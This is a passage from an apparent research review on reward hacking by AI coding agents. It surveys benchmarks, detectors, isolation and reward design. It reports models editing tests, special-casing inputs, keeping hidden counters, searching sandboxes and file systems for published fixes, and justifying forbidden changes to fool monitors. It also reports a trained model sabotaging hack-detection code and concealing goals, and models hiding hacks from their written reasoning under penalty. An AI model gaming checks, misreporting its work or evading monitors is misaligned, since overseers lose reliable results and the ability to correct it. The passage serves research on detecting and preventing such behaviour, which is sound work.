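Hacks are usually hard to count because someone has to judge whether each passing program is genuine. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making tests contradict the task. In one variant they changed a single expected output, and in the other they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the task description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any program that passed must therefore have broken the instructions.

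ImpossibleBench contains 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in two variants. One variant changes an expected output in the tests so that it contradicts the task description, and the other adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. A model can therefore pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed output and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed output, it passed three, or 2.9%. The SWE-bench agents had more tools and could edit a whole project, which gave them more ways to cheat.

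In the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for particular tests, changed how values are compared, and kept hidden counters so that the same call could return different answers.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, where GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On SWE-bench, a stricter prompt lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Cheating rates therefore depend on the prompt and the benchmark as well as the model.

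Newer models still cheat on such tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the 2026 model had a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts. In that case, the models differed by only three attempts when the prompt didn't discourage hacking.

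*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether current models look for answers even when there are none to find. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects. Gui had blocked the network, removed later versions of the code from the project history, and given the agents read-only access. Nearly every model still looked for the published fix. Some searched the project history, then its internal storage, then the rest of the file system. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote in its reasoning that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository.

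Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Gui flagged it on only one task, where it had inspected the installed packages, and considered this ordinary engineering because the task was to repair a build failure. Some of the other models' searches may also have been ordinary engineering, since Gui's most serious category includes listing installed libraries and headers. The study did not include any GPT models.

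Gui argues that models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked the answer. Gui did not train any models, so the study cannot confirm this, but Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

The two studies disagree about how task difficulty affects cheating. Gui saw more attempts to cheat on harder tasks, usually after honest work had stalled. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that even cheating on a difficult SWE-bench task may require understanding a lot of code. Searching for an existing fix requires much less understanding, which may explain the difference.

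### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

A policy that learns to cheat on tests may also learn to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model about possible hacks, either through extra training on synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that they had chosen from Anthropic's production training because they knew these were vulnerable.

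The model learned the hacks, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways the coding reward did not require, on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about concealing harmful aims. It also cooperated with malicious users and, when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

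Safety training on ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave when working as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked better:

- Preventing the hacks during training also prevented the wider misbehaviour.
- Safety training on a more varied set of situations, including agent tasks, reduced the misbehaviour that chat training had missed.
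- Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked almost every time.

The last method is called *inoculation prompting*. It probably works because a model that breaks rules to earn reward comes to treat rule-breaking as part of its character, and giving the model permission to hack means that hacking no longer breaks a rule. The method limits the wider harm but does not make the code correct.

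The researchers supplied the hacks and picked vulnerable environments, so the experiment shows what learned hacking can lead to, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* provides some independent evidence that hacking spreads. It reports that fine-tuning on hacks with minor consequences raised successful hacking on tasks with serious consequences from 28% to 78%. That experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and its synthetic tasks all had a similar structure.

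### Hidden tests and isolated checkers

A policy cannot store the answers to tests it cannot access. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only restored performance on the original tasks. It also stopped agents from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still write code that treated the test inputs as special cases.

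Hiding the tests has little downside for short contest problems, since the policy normally writes its program without seeing them. It is harder when an agent improves its code over many turns and needs feedback. Gehring and colleagues' split between public and private tests suits such agents.

Isolation means keeping the tests, the comparison code and the timer where the program cannot change them, and removing any copy of the answer from the environment. Gui reports an analysis by the coding company Cursor, which found that one leading model made most of its successful fixes by recovering the published solution. The model's score dropped substantially once it could no longer access the project history or the web. In Gui's own experiment, isolation blocked the searches, but the models still attempted them.

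When the reward depends on speed, isolation also requires a timer that covers all the work. Li and colleagues changed theirs to wait for every queue on the GPU and checked that the output was an ordinary, fully calculated result. *SOL-ExecBench* uses several sets of random inputs and clears the GPU's cache before each timed run, which makes stored results less useful. Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to stop the timing trick. They also warn that designers usually discover such flaws only during training, so a checker that resists every known hack may still be vulnerable to others.

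### Better tests and fewer broken tasks

Adding tests makes weak and memorised programs less likely to pass, but the benefit varies by task. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can solve the problem but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the problem is too hard.

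More tests also mean more chances of a wrong expected output. Such an error accidentally recreates the situation in ImpossibleBench, where only a program that accommodates the error can pass. *EvilGenie* (2025) identified nine contest problems whose tests contradicted the description or accepted only one of several valid answers, and models hacked those problems at much higher rates.

Designers can reduce hacking by removing tasks that a known correct program fails. This needs a reliable reference program, and a strict filter may also remove valid problems that are merely hard. Designers can also let the model report a broken task. In ImpossibleBench, allowing agents to stop and ask for human help lowered cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. A designer who used this option in training would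 have to set the reward for a report. If it were too high, the policy would learn to report every hard problem as broken.

The supervised examples used to train a policy before reinforcement learning need filtering too. Zhao and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code*, which found that cheating in just 1% of these examples was enough to cause severe reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

### Penalising the shortcuts that a detector finds

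A designer can also search for hacks and reduce their reward. Suppose an honest attempt earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A hack earns 1 if it escapes detection and $-c$ if the detector catches it, which happens with probability $d$. Hacking earns less than honest work on average when

$$(1-d) - dc < p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{1-d-p}{d}$$

Suppose a passing program earns a reward of 1 and the policy solves a problem honestly 5% of the time. Giving detected hacks a reward of 0 makes hacking less rewarding on average than honest attempts only if the detector catches more than 95% of hacks. If it catches 42%, detected hacks must receive a reward below −1.26.

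Detectors often miss many of these programs. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, language models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on impossible SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified a forbidden change as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation. Detectors for specific, known hacks can produce few false positives. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports an inspection of 400 programs that its criterion had labelled as hacks of two known kinds. All 400 labels were correct, but the inspection could not measure how many hacks the criterion missed.

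The formula also makes detection look more random than it is. A detector tends to miss the same kinds of hack every time, so these still earn the full reward and training can shift towards them. Li and colleagues try to keep up by maintaining a database of known hacks. When a kernel's reward jumps, a second model examines the code alongside the three most similar cases in the database. This can catch variations on a known hack, but a hack that produces only a modest speedup might never trigger the check.

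*MusaCoder* (2026) treats kernels as failures if they call forbidden library functions or show unusually large speedups. The speed rule could reject real improvements. For example, one of *CUDA-L1*'s kernels ran 64 times as fast as the original because it replaced a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler calculation that gives the same result.

Penalising what the policy writes in its reasoning can make hacks harder to find without making them rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related language fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*,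 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop would then mostly reflect a change in how the model wrote about its hacks. In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise written reasoning, which monitors can then still use as evidence. Penalising only the solution avoids this problem, but the policy can still learn hacks that the detector misses.

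### Do partial credit and speed terms create more openings?

Under a binary reward, the main way for a program to earn the reward without doing the task is to make every test appear to pass. Partial credit also rewards programs that only appear to make progress. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B on contest problems in Lua. A correct program earned 1, and a program that ran without error but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2. The average partial reward rose faster than the average full reward. The policy often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as `0`.

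The resulting models solved fewer Lua problems than the comparison model, which was trained without partial credit. According to the paper, the comparison model was trained on Fortran, so the models may also have differed in training language. Even so, the constant-printing programs show that the policy had learned to collect the partial reward without attempting the task. Baronio and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded kernels for compiling.

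Pass-rate rewards are less exposed to hacking, since a program that always outputs the same answer earns credit only on the tests where that answer is correct. But they still reward guessing, especially on yes-or-no problems, and they give partial credit for each hard-coded answer, whereas a binary reward requires the program to pass every test. Li and colleagues compared pass-rate and binary rewards by how many problems each policy solved. They did not measure how often each policy hacked, so their results cannot settle which reward is easier to exploit.

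Speed terms in the reward create an incentive to hack even on problems that the policy can already solve. A hack earns no more than a genuine solution under a binary reward, but if the reward is an uncapped speedup, a false speedup can earn more than every genuine one. A large enough false speedup gives all the genuine kernels in its GRPO group negative advantages.

Gating the speed reward on correctness, as Chambon and colleagues do, stops wrong programs from earning it but does not stop timing tricks, because a program can return the right answer and still falsify its measured running time. The timing incidents show that speed rewards can be hacked, but not how much more often than rewards for correctness alone. No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy with a binary reward and with a gated speed term and counted the hacks under each.
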